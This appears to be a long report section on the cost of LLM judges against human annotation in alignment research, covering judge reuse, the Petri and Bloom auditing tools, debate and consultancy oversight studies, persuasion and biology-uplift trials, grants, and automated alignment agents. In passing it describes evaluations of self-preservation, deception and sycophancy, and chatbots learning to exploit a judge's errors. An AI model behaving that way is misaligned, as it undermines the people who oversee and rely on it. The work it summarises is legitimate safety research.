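The break-even formula assumes that the judge stays useful until it has paid for itself. If a judge needs four projects to recover its development cost but has to be replaced after three, it loses money.

Fine-tuned judges can become less accurate as chatbots improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models in three ways to tell the correct answer from the incorrect one in a pair. The answers came from a weaker group of older or smaller models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Every judge trained on the weaker group's maths answers was less accurate on the stronger group's answers.

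Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers consistently improved their accuracy on such answers, so the old training data was part of the problem. Mistakes by strong models may also be harder to find, which would lower any judge's accuracy. Reuse worked better in the other direction, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers assessed the weaker models' answers nearly as accurately as judges trained on them, and sometimes more accurately.

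A team that expects to compare old and new chatbots should train its judge on the newest outputs it can get. In one study, continuing to train an existing judge on new answers gave more balanced results than training on only old or only new answers. The study covered only questions with a correct answer, and judges of flattery or honesty may become outdated differently.

Singh and colleagues' judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, even when the answers came from the same models. A team that moves from medical advice to legal advice should expect to recheck its judge, and perhaps to rewrite its prompt or retrain it. Those costs belong in D for the new task.

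The best judge for one task may also be poor value for another. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how to divide a budget between judges that differ in price and in how much their scores vary. For each output, the best choice is the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. Suppose one judge costs 1 cent with a variance of 4, and another costs 5 cents with a variance of 0.5. The products are 4 and 2.5, so the more expensive judge gives a more precise score for the same money. On an easier output with variances of 0.5 and 0.4, the products would be 0.5 and 2, so the cheaper judge would be the better choice. The result assumes that both judges are right on average, which a team would have to check first.

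Training a chatbot against a judge limits the judge's reuse more severely, because the chatbot can learn to exploit the judge's errors, and a calibration done before training then no longer holds. Landesberg and Narayan compare this to a known problem in medicine, where a treatment can improve a test result that usually goes with good health and still harm the patient. A team that trains against a judge needs fresh human labels, and preferably a second judge, to measure the result. If the second judge also costs $10,000, the example breaks even in the fourth project with 300 human labels and in the seventh with 2,500.

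A judge can also be given outputs unlike any in the calibration sample. In the programming experiment, 31% of the deliberately faulty programs scored lower than 90% of the calibration programs. The curve is based on little data at such scores, and it is flat below the lowest score in the sample, so it gives bad and very bad outputs the same value. Landesberg and Narayan suggest withholding absolute scores when more than 5% of a system's outputs fall outside the calibrated range and the curve is flat there.

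### Human datasets can be reused too

The break-even formula assumes that every project using human annotation buys new labels, so it overstates the cost of human annotation when a suitable public dataset exists. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that commissioning such data would cost $1.30 per pair, but their four human datasets already existed, and a team can download one of them without paying annotators.

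That changes the helpfulness comparison, where HelpSteer3 needed a $13,000 budget to beat judge-labelled data for two of the three models. For a team that can download the HelpSteer3 pairs, the better data is also cheaper. In the formula, c_h is zero, so the saving is negative and the judge never pays for itself.

Public datasets can be outdated or poor, like the summaries and the Reddit scores in that study, and many alignment projects study a behaviour that nobody has labelled yet.

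The main difference is that human labels apply only to the outputs people rated, while a judge can also label new ones. Human labels of last year's chatbot's outputs can be used to train a new chatbot or test a new judge, but not to measure how often the new chatbot flatters its users. Existing human labels are therefore a better substitute for a judge in training than in measurement.

Human labels can also outlast the judge they were collected for. Salinas and colleagues, for example, tuned their judges on existing Chatbot Arena votes. If a provider withdraws the model behind a judge, the team can use its old reference labels to choose a replacement, then buy a smaller set of new ones to check it on current chatbots. In the sycophancy example, the team would still have the reference labels, which made up about $1,300 of the $3,400 development cost.

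### Why cheaper labels can raise total spending

Cheaper labels make new experiments affordable, so a team may spend more in total. Suppose the team in the break-even example used to spend $13,000 a year on two projects with human labels. With the judge and 300 human labels, each project costs $440. If the team now runs 40 projects a year, it spends $17,600.

| | Two projects, human labels only | 40 projects with the judge |
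|---|---|---|
| Judge development | None | $10,000 |
| Human labels | $13,000 | $15,600 |
| Judge labels | None | $2,000 |
| Total | $13,000 | $27,600 |
| Cost per project | $6,500 | $690 |
| Number of human labels | 10,000 | 12,000 |

Total spending more than doubles, even though each project costs about a tenth as much. People also label more outputs than before, because each new project needs its own check.

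How easily this happens depends on v. With 300 human labels per project, and excluding development costs, the team would have to run about 15 times as many projects before it spent more than it used to. With 2,500 labels, a project costs $3,300, and running twice as many projects would be enough.

Other costs, such as researchers' time, also grow with the number of experiments, and can become the main expense when verdicts are cheap. If each project takes 40 hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour, 40 projects add $80,000, nearly three times the cost of all the labelling.

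Cheap verdicts made possible experiments such as Salinas and colleagues' search for a good judge. Older methods would have cost an estimated $2.2 million, which few academic groups would have paid, so the cheaper search probably added $2,160 of spending rather than saving anyone $2.2 million.

These examples show how total spending could rise, but not that it has risen across alignment research. Extra labels can also bring little benefit, as Banerjee and colleagues found with judge-labelled training data.

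To work out whether its judge has saved money, a team should count only the projects it would otherwise have run with human labels. In the example, those two projects saved $12,120, which covers the $10,000 development cost with $2,120 left over. The other 38 projects cost $16,720 in labels, and the team has to evaluate them by what it learned.

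## Which alignment experiments still need people?

An experiment still needs people when it measures what people believe, do or want. When it measures what a model did, and a rubric can describe the behaviour, a judge model can supply nearly all the labels and people only need to check a sample. Experiments on supervising AI fall in between, because a model can play the human supervisor but may not make the mistakes a person would.

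| What the label records | Example | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model behaved in a certain way | Did the chatbot deceive the user? | A judge, with people checking a sample |
| Whether a supervisor reached the right answer | Did the supervisor notice a false argument? | A model in early tests, people before anyone relies on the result |
| What a person came to think or do | Did the conversation change the user's mind? | Only that person |
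| What a group of people wants | Should a chatbot give religious advice? | Members of that group |

### Behaviours that a rubric can describe

Some alignment tests now use models at every stage. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source testing tool, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour such as deception or sycophancy, and people read the transcripts that look most concerning. In a pilot, Anthropic used 111 instructions on 14 frontier models, so even one conversation for each instruction and model would produce 1,554 transcripts. A team should also read some low-scoring transcripts, in case the judge missed something.

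Petri looks for unexpected faults. A second Anthropic tool measures how often a known fault occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. A model plays the user, and simulates any software the tested model tries to operate, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
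4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sycophancy towards deluded users, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 transcripts in total. Designing and generating the tests took a few days. Labelling each transcript once would take crowd workers 1,600 hours at five minutes per transcript, and would cost about $34,000 at $16 an hour plus the platform's fee.

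To check the judge, the researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. They compared 11 judge models with these labels by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which matter most for the elicitation rate.

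The check used only 40 transcripts, so the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.93. Three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show whether the judge is good at scoring any particular behaviour. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their scores. At the same crowd rate, 300 reference labels for a new behaviour would cost only about $530.

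Researchers can also test a judge without human labels by deliberately creating misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten quirks, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared its scores for the same models with and without them. The scores clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. A model told to misbehave may do so more obviously than one that picked up the fault in training, so this test is probably easier for the judge than real use.

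Even an accurate judge cannot make up for a test that fails to bring out the behaviour being studied. For one quirk, the gap between the quirky and ordinary models was only about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did. People therefore need to read some trial conversations before the main run to check whether the scenarios bring out the behaviour.

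### Models that stand in for human supervisors

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can check the work of a stronger AI system. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and the supervisor picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the supervisor asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much everyday use of AI has the same structure as consultancy, since a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

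Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both people and models as supervisors in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the supervisors could not. Debaters could quote from the story, and software checked whether each quotation was real. Every question had two possible answers, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

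| Method | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of model supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Both models and people were most accurate with debate, less accurate with consultancy, and least accurate unaided. Debate added 28 points to both groups' unaided accuracy, but consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for models. A study with models alone would have found that debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points, more than twice the 10 points that Khan and colleagues found for people.

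The human part of that study took over a thousand hours of annotators' time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as the supervisors throughout to save money and time. This let them cover nine tasks, with 128 questions each and about 5 million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Whether it beat leaving the supervisor to answer alone was less clear. On text questions where the supervisor had the same information as the debaters, the result depended on which model played the supervisor:

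| Supervisor | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The experiment cannot show which of these four is most like a person. Kenton and colleagues list the absence of people as a limitation, and say it is uncertain whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman AI's arguments.

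Real supervisors also have beliefs about how reliable the AI is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time, but not always. In their first study, 192 people discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Anyone who accepted every answer would therefore be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% in Khan and colleagues' consultancy. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

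In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A team that tested only model supervisors might miss this, because a model may not share people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as models learn more of what people know. A model standing in for a participant has different knowledge from a person, so an experiment that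 uses one cannot measure how much of the benefit comes from this strategy.

People's prior beliefs can change which method looks best. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Each method had 448 sessions.

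| Group | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and for sceptics. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate but improved sceptics' accuracy by 5 points. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was small enough to be chance. A model supervisor with no particular beliefs about COVID-19 would have produced one average, hiding the difference between the groups.

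Researchers still use models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, uses weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Using model judges makes sense when a team wants to compare many versions of a method cheaply, or when the real supervisor will be a model. If the supervisor will be a person, the team should test the best few versions on people, including some who expect the AI to be right.

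### Experiments whose subjects are people

Some experiments measure people themselves, so a judge model has nothing to label. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each one to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift compared with the unrelated chat, in points out of 100.

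| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

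The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

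A judge could read these transcripts and guess who had changed their mind, but the researchers would still have to ask the participants to find out whether it was right. The immediate results alone would also have given a very different picture of how much AI persuasion matters. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

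In this study, people were the only source of labels for persuasion, but models labelled accuracy. An automated system extracted the factual claims from the conversations and checked them by web search. Participants would have done this badly, because their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

The experiments have limits that more transcripts would not remove. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a persuader they already knew and trusted might do better against the AI.

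Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) needed people for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* because they were studying a risk that written tests don't measure. Developers worry that chatbots could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but the risk depends on what a beginner can do with the models' answers.

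The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either frontier models and the internet (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people). Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
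|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

Neither measured difference was statistically significant. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

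A judge model could have graded the models' advice, and this would have explained part of the result, since the models often suggested the wrong materials for one task. But it could not have shown whether beginners would ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer or carry out a good one by hand. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The forecasts were also far too high, which is a reason to distrust any prediction, by an expert or a judge model, of what people will do with a model.

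Laboratory instruments produced the trial's labels, so it needed people as subjects but not as annotators. This made the trial expensive, because participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 hours in total. Its estimate may also already be too low, since it tested models from mid-2025 and stronger ones have followed. A cheaper judge would not help with either problem. In such experiments, v equals n in the break-even formula, so a judge saves nothing on the main outcome.

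### Whose values should a model follow?

Some labels record preferences that have no correct answer, and the disagreement between people is then what the experiment measures. Suppose two groups of 100 people each compare a reply that gives religious advice with one that stays neutral. In the first group 70 prefer the religious reply, and in the second group 40 do. Overall, people prefer the religious reply by 110 to 90. A judge model that always picks it matches the overall majority but disagrees with 60% of the second group.

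Such a judge would also get the best possible score on the Alternative Annotator Test. Chehbouni and colleagues warn more generally that a judge's correlation with human labels can look artificially high when people are very uncertain about the labels.

Researchers can see such differences only if a dataset records who gave each label. PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, does this for 1,500 people from 75 countries. It links a survey of each person's background and stated preferences to their ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A team can use it to check whether a judge model agrees equally well with different groups.

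Collecting such data is slow, so some researchers ask a model to answer as a member of a group would. The best results come from models that have a lot of information about real individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant. Its answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence that a model can use what a team already knows about particular people to predict their answers to new questions. The method still needs people, because the participants had to be interviewed first.

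Rahman and colleagues' study gives evidence on the other side. They built model supervisors with the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of different kinds of people, and had them judge claims after a debate:

| Supervisor | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| Model with no profile | 69.8% |
| Models with human profiles | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues see the high accuracy of the models with profiles as promising for supervising AI, and it is, if the aim is to find out which claims are true. But these models were too accurate to simulate people well. They made about 28% fewer mistakes than people did, so a team using them to predict how the public would respond to a debate would be too optimistic. The model with no profile came much closer to people's average accuracy, but that does not show that it got the same claims wrong.

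Simulated members of a group can also agree with each other too much. Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason became worse at predicting where annotators disagree, which suggests that better reasoning alone will not fix this. A team testing a simulation should compare both the average answer and the spread of answers within each group with those of real people. If 70% of a real group prefer one reply and all 100 simulated members prefer it, the simulation matches the group's majority preference but not its distribution of answers.

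Simulated respondents are most useful before a survey begins. A team can use them to find confusing questions, or pairs of replies so similar that nobody would have a preference, and then pay real people to answer the remaining questions. The sample should include enough people from each group to report each group's results separately. With 100 people in a group, a preference share near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to show the 30-point difference in the example above clearly, but not a 5-point difference.

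## Does cheaper judging let more people do alignment research?

Cheap judge labels let more groups run experiments on small models, where labelling is often the largest expense. They help much less when an experiment needs a lot of computing power or experienced researchers. Wider access also may not spread influence more evenly, since the largest organisations can use cheap labels too.

### Access and influence

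Cheaper labels could let more groups run an experiment even as a few organisations produce a larger share of the influential work. For example, the number of groups that can afford the experiment could rise from 20 to 100 while three companies' share of the field's citations rises from half to 70%.

The table shows one way this could happen, using the figures from the break-even example. Human labels cost $6,500 per project. A judge costs $10,000 to develop and then $440 per project, including 300 human labels to check it.

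| Yearly budget for labels | Projects with human labels only | Projects with a judge the group develops | Projects with a borrowed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $13,000 | 2 | 6 | 29 |
| $1.3 million | 200 | 2,931 | 2,954 |

If each group develops its own judge, the middle group, with $13,000, can run three times as many projects as before, and the richest group can run almost 15 times as many. The richest group then runs nearly 500 times as many projects as the middle group, up from 100 times. If every group can use a judge that someone else developed, that ratio stays near 100, and the group with $1,000 can run its first experiments. Published prompts and free tools such as Petri and Bloom may therefore help small groups more than a further fall in the price of a verdict.

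### AlpacaFarm

In an early attempt to widen access, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on human feedback in which OpenAI's models replaced the crowd workers who compare pairs of responses. Researchers could develop a training method on simulated preferences and pay people only once they knew what they wanted to test.

| | Crowd workers | Simulated annotators |
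|---|---|---|
| Labelling 10,000 pairs for training | $3,000 | $60 |
| Evaluating one model on 805 instructions | $242 | About $10 |

Trying 20 versions of a training method would cost a group $7,840 if it paid people throughout. With the simulator, the group could try all 20 for about $250, then spend $3,242 on human training labels and a human evaluation of the best one.

The simulator had to reproduce people's inconsistency as well as their preferences. Dubois and colleagues first used a single GPT-4 prompt, whose labels matched people's about as often as people agreed with each other. But models trained on those labels kept improving throughout training, whereas models trained on human labels improved and then got worse, a pattern called over-optimisation. A researcher relying on that prompt would have missed it. The team therefore used 13 simulated annotators, with different models and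 prompts, and reversed a random 25% of the training labels, after which over-optimisation appeared in the simulator too.

To test the whole process, the researchers compared the simulator's ranking of 11 systems with a ranking based on human feedback. The rank correlation was 0.98 for all 11 systems and 0.94 for only the systems they had trained themselves. A group could therefore use the simulator to choose between methods.

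The same simulator was unsuitable for training the final model, because the noise that made it realistic also made its labels worse for training. People preferred the starting model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 44% of the time. Training on human labels with the best method raised that to 55%. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and training on the noisy simulated labels gave 43%.

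Dubois and colleagues released the simulator, the data and working code for the training methods, most of which ran in under two hours on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors. They also used a slightly different simulated annotator in AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Salinas and colleagues later compared with their much cheaper search. But AlpacaFarm relied on a judge much stronger than the model being trained, which suits a university group studying a 7-billion-parameter model better than a company training the strongest model available.

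### What small projects spend

Some published studies of judges are small enough for a university group to repeat. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models and two simple text-matching rules as judges of trivia answers. Four of the five researchers were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and one was at Meta. Nine models answered 400 questions each, giving people 3,600 answers to label.

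The researchers saved money by first checking whether they needed several labels per answer. Three people each labelled the same 1,200 answers and matched the majority 98.5% of the time on average, so only one person labelled each remaining answer. If the 1,200 were among the 3,600, the study needed about 6,000 human labels. At an assumed 45 seconds per label, the work would take 75 hours and cost $1,600 at the crowd rate used earlier. Only one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, required paid access to a company's model.

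A group with no money for a judge model may still be able to rank models with a simple text-matching rule. One such rule, which marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99. The rule's labels on individual answers were much less reliable, and the method needs questions with short, known answers, which rules out most work on flattery or deception.

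More recent budgets are also modest. At the earlier prices, the judge-labelled data and computing for the study by Banerjee and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology would cost about $8,000. They used only open-weight models, partly so that others could repeat the work without paying for access to a company's model. Salinas and colleagues' search for a judge cost about $2,160, not counting human labels.

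These examples show that useful experiments can cost only a few thousand dollars, but they probably understate the usual cost. Researchers who study cheap methods have more reason than other researchers to keep their budgets small and report them. The figures also leave out the researchers' time.

### One project with and without a judge

Suppose a small group compares seven ways of training a 7-billion-parameter chatbot to flatter less. The group needs 10,000 labeled preference pairs for training, plus labels on 1,000 replies from each of the seven trained chatbots and the original. In the version of the study that uses a judge model, the judge supplies all of these labels, and people also label 500 replies from the original chatbot and 500 from the best trained one.

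The table uses the earlier prices of 67 cents for one crowd label, $2 for three, and 1.25 cents for a judge model's verdict. It assumes 80 two-hour training runs on eight processors, at $2.79 per processor-hour. It also assumes that researchers cost $50 an hour and an experienced supervisor costs $150.

| Item | Human labels only | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, recruitment and pilot | $6,000 | $6,000 |
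| Labels for training | $6,700 | $125 |
| Labels for evaluation | $16,000 | $100 |
| Human labels on two chatbots | None | $2,000 |
| Judge development | None | $3,400 |
| Training runs | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Researchers, 400 hours | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Supervisor, 40 hours | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $58,300 | $41,200 |

Using a judge cuts the cost of labelling, including set-up and the judge's development, from $28,700 to about $11,600. The total falls by only 29%, and researchers' time replaces labelling as the largest cost. The results are also less precise. Even a good judge would at most double the value of the 500 human labels on each of the two chatbots, and people never check the other six.

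The saving looks larger to a university group whose salaries are already paid, because it needs about $7,750 in cash instead of $26,800. The smaller sum is split almost evenly between computing and human labels, and students could raise it far more easily. An independent group with no senior colleague would also have to find a suitable supervisor and pay them another $6,000.

Other projects have costs that a judge barely affects:

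- If training costs rise in proportion to a model's size, the same 80 runs on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $36,000.
- If the team studied an agent powered by a frontier model, producing 5,000 runs of 30 steps each would cost about $13,500 at the earlier prices, before anyone judged them.
- If doctors had to check the 1,000 replies, at $39 each, the human check would cost $39,000 instead of $2,000.

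### Grants and computing credits

Grants can cover the remaining costs. The largest programme here is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched in 2025 with companies, charities and other governments. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant is about £450,000, enough to fund more than a dozen projects like the one in the table.

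The fund also offers computing (up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the news site DIGIT) and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. That advice could matter as much as the money to a group without an experienced supervisor.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. This suggests that many institutions want to do alignment research and lack funds, though some applications may have been weak. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received funding for its "Scientist AI" project.

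It is unclear whether the programme will continue at this scale. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

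Smaller programmes offer credits or support particular kinds of work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers people doing safety research on open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. At the prices in the table, $50,000 would pay for the training runs of about 14 projects. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and charities set up in late 2023, has over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio, the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign among the recipients. Several of their projects test dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, rather than alignment.

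Cheap judging accounts for little of this growth. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity among the Alignment Project's fields, and much work in those fields needs no labels. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund. The company says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects, and it argues independent researchers can test ideas outside any one company's plans. It also says frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models. If that division of work holds, grants could bring in many more groups while a few companies keep running the experiments on the strongest models.

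### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents could reduce spending on researchers' time, the largest expense in the example project. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents to search for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Two of the three researchers were working at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

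For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short description of a method, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They could not train on the benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

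Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score for each benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't get a high score by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 47% but the geometric mean is 34%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

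Cheap automatic scoring made this possible. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per fault, and testing each on four benchmarks of about 200 examples gives about 120,000 answers per fault. One human label on each answer would cost $80,000, and the agents would have to wait for people after every attempt. A judge could score all the answers for about $1,500, and some of the benchmarks used simple rules that cost even less.

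The best methods reduced all ten faults and did better than the untrained model on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. But the check for damage to other abilities was weak, because it could miss a drop of up to 11–13 percentage points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The recruits had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Chen's team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

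The people were at a serious disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas. Because the score was a geometric mean, one bad setting could reduce a promising idea's score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison.

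The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human score they are compared with. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The stated cost is about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. The $4 covers only calls to the model, and the agents worked for much longer. A 48-hour run with five agents would cost $960 in calls, plus $840 for processors if each agent used one throughout at an assumed $3.50 an hour. One human idea cost up to $1,200 in pay. The agents tried around 150 methods for about $1,800, one and a half times as much.

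### Could outsiders repeat the work?

A university group that could afford the small project above could also repeat much of the main experiment. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, and their target models have 2 to 7 billion parameters and open weights. Repeating the experiment for one fault would cost up to about $3,300, including the agents, the processors and a judge for every answer, but not the literature search, the models that checked for cheating or any failed runs.

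The experiments closest to a frontier laboratory's work are harder to repeat. In one, 12 agents spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. That would cost about $8,000 in model calls, plus the cost of much larger training runs. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders cannot repeat that test on any budget without access to the early version.

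An earlier Anthropic project had a larger stated cost. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000 in model calls and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. The team released its code and data, but $18,000 is more than twice the example project's cash budget. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' most effective method produced no significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

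It is unclear how much help agents need from experienced people. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started with a different, loosely described direction. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents with a human researcher's idea, possibly because those agents had already read a survey of the field or used a newer model. If this later result holds more widely, a group without senior researchers could start this kind of project more easily.

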